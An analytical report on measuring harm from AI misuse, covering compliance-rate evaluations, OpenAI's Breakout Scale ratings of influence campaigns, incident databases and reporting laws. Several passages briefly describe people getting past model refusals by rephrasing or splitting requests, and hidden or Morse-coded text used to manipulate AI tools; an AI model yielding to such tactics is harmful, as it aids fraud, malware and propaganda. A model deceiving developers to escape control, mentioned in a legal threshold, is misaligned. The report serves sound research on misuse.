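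To measure the harm directly, researchers could show people a mix of genuine and fake clips every year and record how often they reject genuine clips and how often they accept fakes. Suppose people reject 10% of genuine clips and accept 40% of fakes in the first year, then reject 30% of genuine clips and accept 20% of fakes a few years later. On a test with equal numbers of each, they are wrong a quarter of the time in both years, so their accuracy seems unchanged.

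Suppose viewers used to mistake 10% of genuine clips for fakes and 40% of fakes for genuine clips, and those rates are now 30% and 20%. If 90% of the clips in their feeds are genuine, they used to misjudge 13% of what they saw (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%) and now misjudge 29% (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 20%), even though fakes fool them less often. Researchers would still need to find out how much of the change came from AI fakes and how much from other causes, such as politicians who keep calling the news fake.

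Precautions against misuse also cause gradual harm. UK authorities have urged parents to keep pictures of their children off social media or share them only in private groups, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). A grandmother who no longer sees those pictures is worse off, even if nobody ever made a fake of her grandchild.

### Why these cases don't justify equal counting

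Counting incidents or items is also a weighting, since each record counts as one, and it misjudges harm in most of the cases where counting views does. It gives the Arup theft the same weight as a $50 scam, and a flaw that nobody has exploited the same weight as one that shut down a hospital. It also counts 300 images of one child as 300 separate harms.

Counting every report equally works for Report Remove because each report represents roughly one child and the harm to each child is serious, so the total approximates the number of victims. An equal count of the FBI's 22,364 complaints is less useful because the harm per complaint varies so much.

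For deceptive public posts, views are still a sensible starting point if they come from real people (unlike the fake plays on music services). The other cases need weights closer to the harm itself, such as the number of victims, the money lost or the damage done.

The drawback of using several weights is that analysts can't add victims to dollars or homes without water. Combining them into one index requires a decision, stated or not, about questions such as how many dollars a fake nude of a 14-year-old is worth. Reporting each kind of harm in its own unit is more honest. Governments still have to compare the harms when they set budgets, but separate figures let them see what they are trading off.

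| Kind of harm | Most suitable weight | Role of audience size |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive public posts | Views × persuasive effect, among people with a decision to make | Central |
| Intimate images and images of child abuse | Number of victims and severity for each | Adds to the harm as images spread |
| Fraud | Money lost, ideally relative to what the victim can afford | Large for scams that rely on ads, negligible for targeted ones |
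| Impersonation aimed at officials or executives | Consequences of the decisions they make | Very small |
| Exploited software flaws | Systems attacked and damage done | None |
| Distrust of genuine recordings | Change over time in how often people reject genuine recordings | Matters only through the accumulation of many fakes |

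## Reach in misuse evaluations and threat reports

AI companies publish two main kinds of evidence about misuse. Before releasing a model, they run misuse evaluations, which test whether it helps with harmful requests. After release, some publish threat reports about people they caught misusing it. The evaluations usually leave out the size of the audience, and the threat reports describe it only roughly.

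### From compliance rate to expected harm

A misuse evaluation usually gives a model a list of harmful requests and reports the share it fulfils, called the compliance rate. Each fulfilled request counts as one failure, whether the model writes a fake quotation for someone with 12 followers or someone with a million.

Estimating the harm takes four more terms:

expected harm = attempts × compliance rate × chance of distribution × audience × effect.

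Attempts are the harmful requests that users make, and the chance of distribution is the fraction of the resulting outputs that someone posts or sends. Audience is the average number of views per distributed output, and effect is the average harm per view. The formula suits deceptive public content. For fraud or cyberattacks, money lost or damage done would have to replace audience and effect.

Suppose two models each receive 100,000 harmful requests. The table shows the average views per harmful output, including outputs that nobody posts, so the averages reflect both the chance that an output is posted and the size of its audience.

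| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Harmful outputs | 2,000 | 500 |
| Average views per output | 50 | 1,000 |
| Total views | 100,000 | 500,000 |

Model B has a quarter of Model A's failures but five times the total views. An evaluation that reports only compliance would rank B as safer, but if each view does the same harm, B does five times as much harm as A. B would do less harm than A only if its outputs averaged fewer than 200 views.

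A gap like this could arise because the people who get past a model's refusals are not typical of the people who try. Suppose a model receives 100,000 requests, 99,000 from casual users whose posts get 10 views each and 1,000 from organised operators whose posts get 5,000 each. The model fulfils 1% of the casual users' requests but 20% of the operators', because the operators rephrase a request until it works. Its overall compliance rate is about 1.2%.

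The people who made requests have an average audience of about 60 views, so multiplying that by the 1,190 outputs predicts about 71,000 views in total. But 200 of those outputs went to operators, so the true total is about 1,010,000 if users post everything they get. An analyst therefore has to measure the audience of the model's outputs, not the audience of everyone who made a request.

### What a laboratory can measure, and when

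A laboratory can measure the compliance rate before release by testing the model on prepared requests. It can also estimate the effect per view with experiments like those on chatbots and voters. The number of attempts, the chance of distribution and the size of the audience depend on what users do, so the laboratory can measure them only after release. Until then, it can forecast them from the logs of earlier models.

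A company that lets people download its model can't count attempts even after release, because users run the model on their own computers. The Chinese "cyber special operations" that OpenAI described in February 2026 used locally run versions of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, so the developers of those models might never have seen the requests.

To estimate distribution, a company could draw a random sample of outputs that it has flagged as harmful, search for them online and record their views. OpenAI's investigators did something similar on a small scale when they found six of the seven "Fish Food" tweets on X. The fraction found will usually be too low, because a search misses private messages and text that was edited before posting. In two other operations that OpenAI disrupted, for example, someone had removed the long dashes that readers associate with AI writing before the articles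 appeared online. The average audience will also vary widely between samples unless they are large, because a few posts get most of the views.

The compliance rate is easier to measure, but it depends heavily on which requests the evaluators choose. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests for malicious code ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for components that have innocent uses, and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. The model would have refused everything in an evaluation made up of openly malicious requests. But counting it as a failure whenever the model supplied such a component would penalise it for helping ordinary programmers.

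Partial help is hard to score too. In another case, users who were probably in China asked ChatGPT to propose a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media. The response, about 500 words long, included advice on storing and managing data but not on collecting it. An evaluator who must choose between "complied" and "refused" could defend either label.

AI doesn't increase output and reach equally. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Ben Nimmo, who investigates covert campaigns for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helped operators produce more content and better translations but did not solve their main problem, distribution. If that is still true, ten times as many posts could bring far fewer than ten times as many views.

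Some risk assessments do include distribution. The framework that compared the cost of persuading a voter by chatbot and by traditional campaigning included the cost of reaching people, which compliance rates and measures of persuasiveness leave out.

### What the model adds to existing tools

The formula includes harm that people would have done without the model. Subtracting that harm can change the ranking again. Suppose the people behind model B's 500,000 views would have got 450,000 with another tool, while model A's users would have given up. Model B then adds 50,000 views and model A adds 100,000.

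A model's refusal can be poor evidence of the outcome. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

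An evaluation would have counted the model's refusal as a success, even though the campaign took place. The refusal may still have been useful, because the campaign did badly. None of the related YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. A plan written with ChatGPT might have worked better, or it might have made no difference.

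OpenAI's October 2025 report says that its models gave the hackers it had caught no "novel offensive capabilities". This is narrower than saying the models gave them no benefit. It also says that one group used ChatGPT mainly to work more efficiently, for example when writing phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other information). Someone who goes from writing 10 such emails a day to 100 has no new capability but makes ten times as many attempts.

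The same report estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it for scams. This compares numbers of uses, so it doesn't show that the model prevents more fraud than it causes. A person who asks about a suspicious text message usually protects one household, and might not have paid anyway. A scammer may send a single ChatGPT-written message to thousands of people.

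### The Breakout Scale

Investigators of real campaigns can see some of what happened after the model produced its output, but they seldom have complete view counts. OpenAI therefore uses the Breakout Scale to rate most of the influence operations it reports. (An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it.) Nimmo proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) so that researchers could compare operations as they found them, using evidence that others could check.

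| Category | How far the operation spreads |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

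None of the definitions includes a number of views. A campaign moves up when it crosses into new communities or platforms, when someone more prominent repeats it, or when someone acts on it. In the referendum example, the fake recording of the mayor got 230,000 views but could not rise above Category Two while it stayed on one platform. It would reach Category Four if a regional newspaper reported it as genuine, Category Five if a well-known politician shared it, and Category Six if the council postponed the vote because of it.

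This has some advantages over counting views. Readers may trust a newspaper more than an anonymous account, so each view of the newspaper's story could have a larger effect. A postponed vote is also direct evidence that the recording changed a decision, which view counts can't establish. But Category Six mixes consequences with content, so its definition, read literally, includes a call for violence that nobody sees.

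### How OpenAI has rated real campaigns

The table lists nine campaigns that OpenAI described between October 2025 and October 2026.

| Campaign | Report | Category | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop News" | October 2025 | Two | About 255,000 YouTube views, but no sign of wider sharing |
| "Fish Food" | February 2026 | Top of Three | Wide spread on X and Telegram |
| "Trolling Stone" | February 2026 | Low Four | Articles on Argentine news sites |
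| "No Bell" | February 2026 | Low Four | Articles on African news sites |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | June 2026 | Two | Little engagement from real users |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | June 2026 | One | Little or no engagement, all on X |
| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Low Three | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| "Bogus Bylines" | October 2026 | Four for articles, Two for comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
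| "Dark Clark" | October 2026 | Five | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials |

The lowest-rated campaign used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons that criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) reports that fake accounts posted the comments and cartoons on X, where most got little or no visible response.

The "Trolling Stone" campaign, whose fake accounts were each meant to post 20 times a day, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and attacked the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but it reached the low end of Category Four because regional news outlets appear to have published some of its articles.

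"No Bell" got the same rating for similar reasons. One of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. But African news sites ran articles credited to its "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that he exists. His name appears on 53 articles online.

Both campaigns rank above "Fish Food", even though the Rybar network behind it has a Telegram channel with about 1.4 million subscribers. One of its AI-written tweets also got over 150,000 views. OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet repeat its content, so it stayed in Category Three. "Fish Food" would rank far above the other two if the ranking used only social media audience. OpenAI gives no readership figures for the planted articles, so it is unclear which of the three campaigns reached the most people.

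The August 2026 campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of 36 sampled articles on its website were copies of other people's work. The campaign's social media posts typically got few views, and its sizeable audiences were mainly on Telegram channels. OpenAI considered the campaign important more for the credible-looking institution it had built than for its audience. A measure of views up to August would give that institution no weight, though the operators could have used it later.

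### What Category Four and Category Five can hide

In October 2026, OpenAI reported an Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", that pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven fake journalists. One outlet that published the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles, which often drew few comments or reactions (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

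Some of these outlets were also easier to publish in than "mainstream media" suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), one fake journalist posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication, so publishing there is more like posting on social media. Other outlets accepted the campaign's articles, so the rating may still be right, but the number of placements probably overstates how many editors the campaign fooled.

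The Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", is the first that OpenAI has put in Category Five. Its operators appear to have controlled a research centre in Latin America through a fake persona, Mia Clark. The centre's staff seem not to have known they were working for Russians. The operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

The operators claimed to have sent a fake email from an education authority in Lima, telling Peruvian schools to hold events that mentioned the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. Bot Mutiny reports that matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. That reaction comes close to the definition of Category Five, since a politician who condemns a false story can still bring it to more people. If any school had held such an event, the campaign would arguably have reached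 Category Six.

During protests in Bolivia, the group also released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government denied it. Johnson treats such denials as a sign that a story has grown too big to ignore, but an official may also deny a rumour early to stop it from growing, which could make a small campaign look large. A denial also doesn't show how many people believed the claim.

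OpenAI warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the operators' own reports are poor evidence of impact. This is a common problem for threat reports, because the clearest descriptions of a campaign's success often come from people trying to impress their bosses or clients.

The rating also covers the whole campaign, not AI's part in it. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and most of the research centre's published material appears to have been original work by its staff. They did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, but the "Category Five" rating doesn't mean that ChatGPT's output alone would have spread as far. OpenAI said that this campaign and the Iranian one closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

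### Why the ratings can't be added or averaged

The Breakout Scale is ordinal, so its numbers rank campaigns but don't measure the distance between them. Category Four is higher than Category Two but doesn't mean twice the impact, and five Category One campaigns don't equal one Category Five campaign. Averaging categories is also misleading. "Bogus Bylines" got a Four for its articles and a Two for its comments. The average is Three, the category for campaigns that spread through several communities on several social media platforms, but neither part of this campaign did that.

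An analyst can safely count how many campaigns reached each category. But each rating is based on the part of the campaign that reached furthest, so an analyst can learn little from it about the rest of the campaign. "Trolling Stone" placed a few articles in regional outlets and "Bogus Bylines" placed nearly 100 around the world, yet both are in Category Four.

Investigators can also get the rating wrong. OpenAI first put "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed at Africa and the UK, in Category Three because British websites appeared to be its partners. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Two after the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to put content on the sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI could not confirm how the "Trolling Stone" articles got onto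 Argentine news sites, so the "Trolling Stone" rating could also change.

A single number leaves out much of the variation in reach within the "Stop News" campaign. Its 50 YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views, and individual videos with its AI-generated newsreader had between 87 and 63,300. The campaign's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Publishing such figures next to each rating would let readers compare campaigns by views as well as by category.

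The scale is least useful for operations not aimed at a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works well for campaigns that need to go viral but is limited for others. In a 2025 case called "Vague Focus", OpenAI rated the public part at the low end of Category Two but had too little evidence to rate the covert part, which included attempts to manipulate individuals. If the covert part worked, that rating would understate the harm.

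Other ways of rating impact exist, but switching between them is difficult. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several and notes that they use different terms. Some assess a campaign's "effect" and others its "effectiveness", and a campaign can have a large effect without achieving what its operators wanted.

### Which campaigns appear in the reports

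OpenAI's published ratings seem to have risen. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, which covered OpenAI's first five cases in 2024, rated none above Category Two. "Stop News", "Vague Focus" and another 2025 case, "Uncle Spam", were also rated Category Two. But six of the eight 2026 campaigns in the table reached Category Three or higher.

The highest rating would probably have risen even if campaigns had not improved, because OpenAI has now exposed about 30 of them. If each campaign has a 1 in 30 chance of reaching Category Five, the chance that at least one does is 16% among the first five and 64% among all 30. The larger number of campaigns doesn't explain why so many of the 2026 ratings are above Two. Operators may have become better at placing articles in news outlets, or OpenAI may have become better at finding those articles or more inclined to publish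 cases that include them.

OpenAI has also concluded that operations tend to reach further when they get content into real media than when they rely on fake accounts. If OpenAI judges reach by the Breakout Scale, this is partly true by definition, because any operation that mainstream media amplify is in Category Four. Testing the claim properly would require knowing how many people read the articles.

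A company can publish a case for reasons other than its reach. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns that found almost no real audience. "Data Center Bandwagon" blamed American data centres for higher electricity bills, and "Tech and Tariffs" was connected to accounts that falsely claimed OpenAI had lost control of users' data. The report says the campaigns matter because they show which arguments Chinese operators are testing, not because they changed anyone's mind.

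That is a reasonable argument, but OpenAI wants to build data centres and was a target itself. CyberScoop noted that the company is not neutral, but also that the report doesn't blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres. The choice of cases affects any statistic based on them. Including two campaigns because of their subject lowers the typical rating, while including others because they were unusually elaborate may raise it. To correct for this, readers would need to know how many campaigns OpenAI found but chose not to publish.

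Each company also sees only part of a campaign. The person behind "No Bell" asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's model, Gemini, and the people behind "Stop News" made videos with tools from companies that OpenAI could not identify. Adding up several companies' reports could therefore count the same campaign more than once. The total also depends on whether one counts operations or the groups responsible. In 2025, OpenAI linked the actor behind "A2Z", an operation it had disrupted the year before, to an operation that Anthropic had exposed, which makes two operations by one group.

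All of these reports miss campaigns that never use a major company's model or that use one carefully enough to avoid detection. Careful operators may also be better at reaching people, in which case the published cases would underestimate how far AI-assisted campaigns spread. But operators who reach many people are easier to find because they attract more attention from journalists and platforms. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

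### Why low reach so far doesn't limit the next case

The audience figures in threat reports also come from campaigns that someone interrupted. The operators of the campaign against Takaichi reported losing almost 200 social media accounts in the first few days. Its low view counts are good evidence of what such a campaign achieves when platforms respond quickly, but not of what it would achieve if platforms stopped looking for such campaigns.

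Interruption matters less for campaigns that had already run for a long time. The first "Bogus Bylines" article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025 and the last from October 2026, so the operators had more than a year to find readers. Banning accounts also doesn't always end a campaign. "Stop News" returned to ChatGPT within a year of OpenAI's first report on it.

Thirty campaigns are also too few to rule out rare campaigns that do much more damage. If none of the 30 had reached Category Six, the true rate could still be nearly 1 in 10, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit holds only if the published campaigns are a random sample of all campaigns, which they are not.

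Total views are even harder to predict. If nothing about the campaigns changes, there is an even chance that one of the next 30 will have a larger audience than any of the first 30. With the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier (α = 1.2), there is about a 6% chance that the largest of the next 30 will have at least ten times the audience of the largest so far. A laboratory that estimates the audience term from past campaigns should therefore report a high estimate as well as an average, since a single future campaign could account for most of the total.

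## Incident databases and reporting laws

A threat report covers what one company found on its own service. Incident databases draw on the press and the public, so they cover more kinds of misuse. Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news story through a web form. An editor then decides whether the story describes a new incident, adds to one already in the database, or doesn't qualify.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 had between 1 and 58 reports each. Contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. A few people, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each, so the contents depend heavily on what those people choose to look for.

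The database keeps a separate list of "issues", which are alleged harms that have not yet happened or been detected. McGregor and colleagues give the example of research showing that a few marks on a street sign can fool an AI system, which is an issue because nobody has used the trick to cause harm. A self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anyone is an incident, because it nearly caused harm.

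The editors also proposed a category called "variants" for near-duplicates. A variant has the same causes as a known incident, produces similar harm and involves the same AI system. If a chatbot gives 5,000 people the same dangerous advice about a medicine, the database could record one incident and 4,999 variants. The database's total would rise by 1 or by 5,000, depending on whether it counts variants.

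### How merging changes the total

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026. Two delivery robots crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, and each crash has its own entry. A network of investment scams that used 15,500 web domains has one entry, and so does Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users.

Counting each domain and banned user separately would raise the total from 148 to more than 23,600. The batch also includes 14 entries about AI fakes in the politics of Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. One fake shows voters arriving at an airport to support the politician Albin Kurti, and another shows voters arriving to oppose him. Counting these 14 entries as one long-running problem would lower the total to 135.

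The AI Incident Database records some campaigns as single entries. One entry covers Russia's use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes the same difficulty in deciding what counts as one incident with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the whole scandal as one incident or record a separate incident for each family.

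Kosovo has so many entries because Atherton, an editor of the database, noticed fakes around the election there and then searched older local coverage for more. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The search was still worthwhile because few people outside Kosovo would otherwise have heard of these cases.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses language models to classify events and merge duplicates. A news service first scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model compares the event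 with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them.

The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, which helps explain why it can split one incident across several entries.

OECD's *AIM* (2025), the monitor's continuously updated website, listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in September 2026. Some of the latest 16 entries grouped events incorrectly. Two entries, dated a day apart, seem to describe the same disclosure by Anthropic about people misusing its models. Another entry combined a break-in by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit.

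Eight of the 16 entries were hazards, and at least four of those were only warnings or debates, including a speech by a bank's chief executive about job losses. The AI Incident Database would probably have classed these as issues or left them out. Quoting the 17,048 as a number of harmful events therefore overstates what the monitor found.

The OECD's monitor can also count a study as an incident. In September 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots had given false information in 35% of its tests, up from 18% a year earlier. The monitor's entry, *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year*, lists 19 articles about the audit. The monitor's models labelled 18 of them as incidents and one as a hazard, so the entry was classified as an incident.

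The audit describes a failure rate in a test, not an event with known victims. The chatbots might have misled millions of people or very few, depending on how often users asked similar questions and whether they believed the answers, but the audit counts as one incident in either case.

### Why the totals are rising

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's monitor reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. TechRound puts the AI Incident Database's 2025 count at 346. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database changes even for past years, so the total for a given year can depend on when it was counted.

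Growth continued in 2026. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) covers 101 new entries from August to October 2025, and the next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers 108 from November to January. Going by the entry numbers, another 109 followed from February to April, before the 148 from May to July. AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* showed incident 1697 in late September, which implies the faster pace continued.

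The number of new entries rose by 47% from the first of these periods to the last. Without the entries from Kosovo, of which there were at least 15, including one about a scam, the rise would be about 32%. Many of the new entries also describe old events. Only about a third of the first 122 entries in the May to July batch have an incident date in those three months, and one describes an incident from 2020.

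Several factors multiply to produce a total:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful events per use × fraction that the press reports × fraction of those that enter the database × entries per event.

If people used AI 30% more in 2025 and the press reported a 20% larger share of harmful events, recorded incidents would rise by 56% (1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56). That would explain the whole increase from 233 to 362, even if AI were no more dangerous per use. Total harm would still have risen by 30%. These percentages are illustrative, but *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny.

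The OECD corrects for press interest by dividing incidents by all AI-related news events. In an OECD analysis, this ratio stayed stable while the number of incidents rose, and according to the monitor's website, it has fallen. The ratio is only a partial correction, because the denominator includes product launches and company results. If AI news and AI incidents both double, the ratio stays the same. Whether AI has become more harmful per use then depends on how much use has grown, which news data don't measure.

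Changes in method can also affect the trend. In November 2024, the OECD replaced its older software with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match. Until it finishes, a jump around that date could come from the new labels.

Comparing types of harm avoids some of these problems, since a general rise in coverage should affect every type. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. General press interest does not easily explain a rise that large, though journalists may have become especially keen on stories about deepfake scams.

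*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's data into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes, but a theme's share can fall even while its count rises.

Two independent databases could help researchers estimate how many incidents both had missed. If one holds a incidents, the other holds b, and m appear in both, the total is roughly

a × b ÷ m.

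If one database has 300 incidents, the other has 3,000 and 150 appear in both, the estimated total is 6,000. But the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely on news, so a widely covered incident is likely to appear in both. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. An incident that no journalist would cover cannot appear in either database.

Aviation has better incident data than AI because it draws on more sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that American reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Analysts could distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in reporting if they had a similar estimate for AI incidents each year.

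### What unweighted records are good for

An unusual case can be useful even if it affected few people. The May to July batch includes a court filing in Brazil with hidden text reportedly meant to manipulate an AI tool, and a message in Morse code that reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Developers can test their systems against both tricks without knowing how common they are.

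Researchers can also use incident records to compare how people react to similar failures. Richards and colleagues found official responses from the developer or operator in only 48 of the 962 incidents. Accountability did not seem to be greater when there was an identifiable company to blame, and deepfakes from unknown makers led to some of the strongest demands for new laws. These patterns are suggestive at best, because there were so few responses and journalists chose which incidents to cover.

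The records are less useful for finding out why a system failed, because news stories seldom contain enough technical detail. Richards and colleagues describe an exception, a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind one fatal self-driving car crash. That study could draw on official investigations, which most incidents never get. Engineers may learn more from one thorough investigation than from hundreds of short entries.

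### Severity grades

Some projects grade incidents by severity instead of treating them all equally. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had two people classify each incident in an early set of about 100. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* lists 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. An unweighted count of these incidents would therefore consist mostly of small harms.

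The grades combine how badly people suffered with how many suffered. "Severe" covers a small number of deaths or grave injuries, while the top grade, "critical", covers many deaths. Multiplying the grade by the number of victims would count the victims twice. Near misses get the same grade as the harm they nearly caused, so a count of "severe" incidents could include some in which nobody was hurt.

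This early set provides little information about misuse, because CSET classed 72 of the incidents as accidents and only 4 as deliberate or expected. The scale could still work for misuse, but the grades might be distributed very differently for scams and fake nudes.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies a similar scale to many more cases. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the news reports behind each entry in the AI Incident Database and scores ten types of harm, such as financial loss and privacy infringement. The scores run from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents.

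Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, states that score levels are comparable only within each type of harm, so a 3 for financial loss is not meant to equal a 3 for physical harm. Adding up the ten scores, or averaging them across incidents of different types, would therefore give a number with no clear meaning.

### Filtering by people harmed or exposed

The tracker also counts the people an incident harmed separately from the people it exposed to risk. Users can show only medium- and high-severity incidents that affected more than 1,000 people or more than one million. A fake video with two million viewers could pass the one-million threshold for exposure without passing the 1,000 threshold for harm.

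Filtering incidents by severity and number of people affected changes which trends stand out. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Number of People Affected*, the number of high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people rose sharply in 2024. Among medium- and high-severity incidents that harmed more than 1,000 people, those involving malicious actors have increased significantly in the past two years. This is evidence that the overall rise in malicious use isn't just an accumulation of small cases.

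The thresholds are crude, but a bigger problem for measuring reach is that the chart shows only medium- and high-severity incidents. It would leave out a mildly misleading video with 50 million viewers because low-severity incidents are removed before audience size is considered.

Many news reports don't give the number of people affected. Paeth and colleagues list the number harmed or exposed among the facts that editors often can't find. If the language model leaves the number blank, the incident drops out of the filtered chart. If it fills in a guess, a chart of "people affected" may partly show how language models fill gaps in news stories.

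### How reliable the scores are

Spot-checks by Mylius suggested that in about 20% of incidents, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points on a five-point scale. A two-point difference can mean that a minor harm is rated as a major one.

A later test compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

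κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement ÷ average squared disagreement expected by chance).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The two experts' severity ratings scored only 0.31 before discussion, so their squared disagreement was 69% of what chance would produce.

Several models matched or beat that score, but it is a low standard. The comparison also favours the models somewhat. Their scores compare their ratings with those the experts agreed on after discussion, whereas the experts' score compares two individual sets of ratings, each with its own mistakes. Ten incidents are also too few to settle whether the models match the experts.

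The stronger result is that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same classification 94% of the time when it repeated the task. A consistent model can still be wrong, but consistent errors distort a trend less than changing ones, as long as the kinds of incidents and news reports stay similar.

Errors matter most for rare, severe incidents. Suppose that 80 of the 1,600 incidents are truly severe. If the model recognises 90% of them and wrongly labels 3% of the other 1,520 as severe, it will label about 118 incidents as severe, about 46 of them wrongly. An editor could remove most of these errors by checking only the 118, though this would not recover the severe incidents the model missed.

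### What triggers a legal report

Databases depend on journalists noticing a harm, but some laws require companies to report incidents themselves. The table compares three of them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries; a single death or injury in some cases | Largely follows California | One death or case of serious harm to health |
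| Money | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss from a single incident | Largely follows California | No fixed amount, but "serious harm to property" |
| Infringed rights | Not a trigger | Not a trigger | Breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights |
| Number of people exposed | Not a trigger | Not a trigger | Not a trigger |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |

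California requires developers to report a single death or injury if it happens because they lose control of a model or because someone steals its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. But for most misuse, the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply.

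The $1 billion threshold is very high for fraud. AI-related losses in all the complaints the FBI received in 2025 totaled $893 million, which would fall short even if one scammer had caused them all. California's definition also covers theft only when the AI acts without meaningful human oversight, so a gang that directs its own chatbots could steal more than $1 billion without triggering this rule.

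The EU's triggers are broader, because one death or one serious breach of rights can be enough to require a report. But the main reporting duty, in Article 73, applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. A separate duty covers serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, but an ordinary video generator may fall outside both duties.

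The EU gives providers only two days to report a "widespread infringement", which involves people in several member states. Spread across countries shortens the deadline for harm that already has to be reported, but it doesn't make mild harm reportable.

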